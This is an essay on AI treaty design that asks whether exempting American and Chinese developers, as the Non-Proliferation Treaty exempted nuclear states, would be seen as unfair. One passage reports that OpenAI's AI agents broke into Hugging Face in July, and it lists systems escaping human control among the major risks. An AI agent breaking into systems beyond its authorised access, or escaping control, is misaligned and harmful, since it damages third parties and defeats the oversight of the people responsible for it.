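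Kroenig (2016), in *US nuclear weapons and non-proliferation*, found that American nuclear posture explained little or nothing about other states' decisions on proliferation after controlling for security, economic and political factors. But he measured posture largely by the size of the American arsenal, and Knopf argues that other governments pay more attention to whether the five recognized nuclear states seem to intend to keep their weapons permanently. Kroenig's result is therefore stronger evidence against the idea that warhead cuts earn gratitude than against the idea that a permanent exemption causes resentment.

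Experiments on individuals give some support to Tannenwald and Knopf. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money with another, and both get nothing if the second player refuses. Players often turn down offers of less than a fifth of the sum, although accepting would leave them better off. Harald Müller, a German arms control scholar, cites experimental economics among half a dozen fields in the Hiroshima Report (2013) to argue that perceived justice affects the nuclear regime too. But a diplomat follows government instructions and may have to explain the loss of a trade deal, so a government might accept an offer that an individual would reject.

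Survey experiments address the political question more directly. In *Mass support for global climate agreements depends on institutional design* (2013), Bechtel and Scheve asked about 8,500 people in France, Germany, Britain and the United States to choose between hypothetical climate agreements. People preferred agreements that covered more countries, divided the costs according to familiar ideas of fairness, and imposed a small penalty on countries that missed their targets. An AI treaty that left out the two leading countries would do poorly on coverage and fairness.

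In *The Diplomacy of Whataboutism and U.S. Foreign Policy Attitudes* (2024), Chow and Levin showed Americans a US criticism of another country and, in some versions, that country's reply that the United States had done the same. The reply reduced support for the criticism and for sanctions, especially if the American misdeed was similar and recent. If Washington excused an American developer and then wanted to punish a Brazilian one for the same breach, Brazil could point to the exemption. That might weaken support for the penalty among American voters, even though they would have no grievance of their own about the exemption. Both studies measured opinions, though, and governments often enforce unpopular policies.

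China has already made equal treatment a condition in AI diplomacy. On 30 August 2026, a social media account affiliated with Chinese state television set out terms for the AI talks planned for September, including a demand that American rules first bind American companies. Officials often use the account to signal policy, according to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026). In the translation the Center for American Progress quotes, the account asked whether Washington should not first investigate its own companies, publish the purposes, scope and rules of their "identification mechanisms", and require outside audits.

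The Center for American Progress considers these demands mostly met. It adds that the US government's voluntary testing framework exempts Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so American models face more restrictions in the United States than Chinese ones do. An Illinois law will also require independent audits of frontier developers from January 2028. But while the framework stays secret, Beijing cannot confirm that Washington applies its rules equally.

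The post may have been mostly a bargaining move, since it included a request for proof about American companies before China offered to restrict its own. But an American exemption would have made the post much easier to write. China also benefits from the nuclear exemption and would probably want one for AI, so it objects less to inequality in general than to an exemption only for Americans.

### Where AI differs from nuclear weapons

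The Non-Proliferation Treaty could achieve most of its purpose without binding the five nuclear-weapon states, because it mainly aimed to stop more countries from getting the bomb. An AI regime would mainly need to restrain the companies already in the lead. Suppose, with invented figures, that countries without the technology account for 80% of nuclear risk but only 20% of AI risk, and that rules halve the risk from whoever they bind. Rules that bound everyone would cut either risk by 50%. If they exempted the leaders, they would still cut nuclear risk by 40%, but AI risk by only 10%.

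The right figures depend on the danger. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026) lists four that worry many governments: cyberattacks, help with biological or chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and systems that escape human control. Limits on other countries could considerably reduce the first two, because terrorists and criminals might get a dangerous model from a careless developer anywhere. Loss of control is likely to begin with the most capable systems, and the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July belonged to OpenAI. Exempting the leading countries would therefore leave the risk of losing control almost unchanged.

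Deterrence also works differently for AI. A nuclear-weapon state can keep its warheads in storage for decades, and fear of retaliation gives it a reason not to use them. That fear does nothing to prevent an accident during a training run. AI companies immediately deploy their models to hundreds of millions of people and train the next ones as soon as they can.

Commercial rivalry would make an AI exemption harder to defend than the nuclear one, because OpenAI and Mistral compete for the same customers, while the five nuclear-weapon states do not sell warheads to the public. If only Mistral needed a licence, France would be giving up some of its own company's market share for the sake of global safety, and OpenAI's shareholders would get part of the benefit.

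Deciding who qualified would also be difficult. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's cutoff was a nuclear explosion before 1967, which was easy to verify. If an AI treaty exempted every country whose developers had trained a model above a certain size by a certain date, governments would have a reason to hurry their companies past that size before the deadline. Exempting the United States and China by name would avoid the rush, but the list would look arbitrary if a developer elsewhere caught up.

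### What the other countries would get

Countries that gave up nuclear weapons were promised access to peaceful nuclear technology and eventual disarmament by the five recognized nuclear-weapon states. The obvious AI equivalent of the technology promise is access to frontier models. According to GCSP, India and many other countries in the global South judge AI rules largely by who can use these models and on what terms.

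A superpower could offer such access by letting foreigners send requests to models in its own data centres, without giving them the ability to train a model. Nuclear suppliers have tried something similar. Under proposals for international fuel banks, countries could buy reactor fuel without building enrichment plants, which can also make material for bombs. Tannenwald reports that Iran's ambassador to the IAEA called one such bank "nuclear apartheid" as well. The United Arab Emirates agreed to give up enrichment in return for nuclear trade with the United States. South Korea, a close American ally, resisted similar limits and thought it unfair that Washington let Japan enrich uranium.

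Countries might resent an AI treaty that let them rent models but not train them, and they would also have to trust the supplier not to cut them off. In June the Fable order cut off every foreign user within hours. China's alternative is to release models that anyone can download. This makes the promise of continued access more believable because no government can take the models back, but it also means nobody can withdraw a model that proves dangerous. A treaty could instead guarantee access to approved models and require the supplier to give notice and reasons before ending it, except in an emergency.

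The equivalent of a disarmament pledge would be a promise to bring American and Chinese developers under the common limits by a set date, or once inspectors could reliably check them. Other countries would look for signs that the promise was serious. Tannenwald notes that the Obama administration ratified modest cuts in New START while committing itself to an expensive modernization of the American arsenal, which made many countries doubt its intentions. A government that promised to restrain its AI companies while helping them build much larger training centres would invite the same suspicion.

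### Ways to make special treatment more acceptable

Treaty drafters could reduce the unfairness in several ways, none of which would make a superpower obey.

| Remedy | What the superpower would accept | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Declared exemption with duties | Inspections, incident reports and shared safety research | It might neglect the duties without penalty |
| Equal rules enforced at home | The common limit, applied by its own regulator | The regulator could excuse a favoured company |
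| Automatic penalties | Trade restrictions that start without a vote | It might refuse to join, or leave |
| Expiry date | An end to the exemption unless other members renew it | It might threaten to leave as the date approached |

Attaching duties to a declared exemption would bring it closer to what Bull and Simpson had in mind. The superpowers could begin with duties that demand little of them. GCSP suggests that companies report serious AI incidents within about 72 hours, in line with rules in aviation and nuclear power. The Center for American Progress wants the United States and China to publish their research on keeping AI systems under control, and argues that some US research would be worth publishing even if China did not reciprocate. Inspections by other members would be a bigger concession, but they could give smaller countries a warning they would not otherwise get. A superpower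 might accept all these duties and still train whatever AI systems it wanted.

Equal rules enforced by each company's home regulator would meet the Chinese demand most directly, as long as outsiders could check the results. The regulator would need to publish its decisions and let independent auditors see the evidence. If it kept excusing its own country's companies, the rules would become equal in name only, though outsiders could at least see this early from the published decisions.

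If penalties were automatic, the same breach would initially bring the same penalty in any country. Members could still spare a superpower, but they would have to suspend the penalty openly and give a reason. Automatic penalties would help with integrity more than with deterrence, and they are also the remedy a superpower would be most likely to reject during negotiations.

An expiry date would supply the end point that Tannenwald considers essential. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's initial 25-year term gave its other members similar leverage over the five nuclear-weapon states. In 1995 they gave up that leverage, the best they had, by making the treaty permanent in return for promises of future action, including work towards a Middle East free of nuclear weapons. At the 2000 review conference the five also agreed to thirteen steps towards disarmament, but by 2005 the United States and others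 would not reaffirm them.

An AI treaty could avoid this by making the exemption end automatically, perhaps after three years, unless most of the non-exempt members voted to renew it. Twenty-five years would be far too long for a technology that changes this quickly. When the exemption lapsed, a superpower's developer would need a licence like any other. If its government refused, the other members could let their own obligations lapse too, but that would free developers in their countries to take the same risks. They would more likely stay in the treaty and refuse to accept anything stricter, as many members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty have done.
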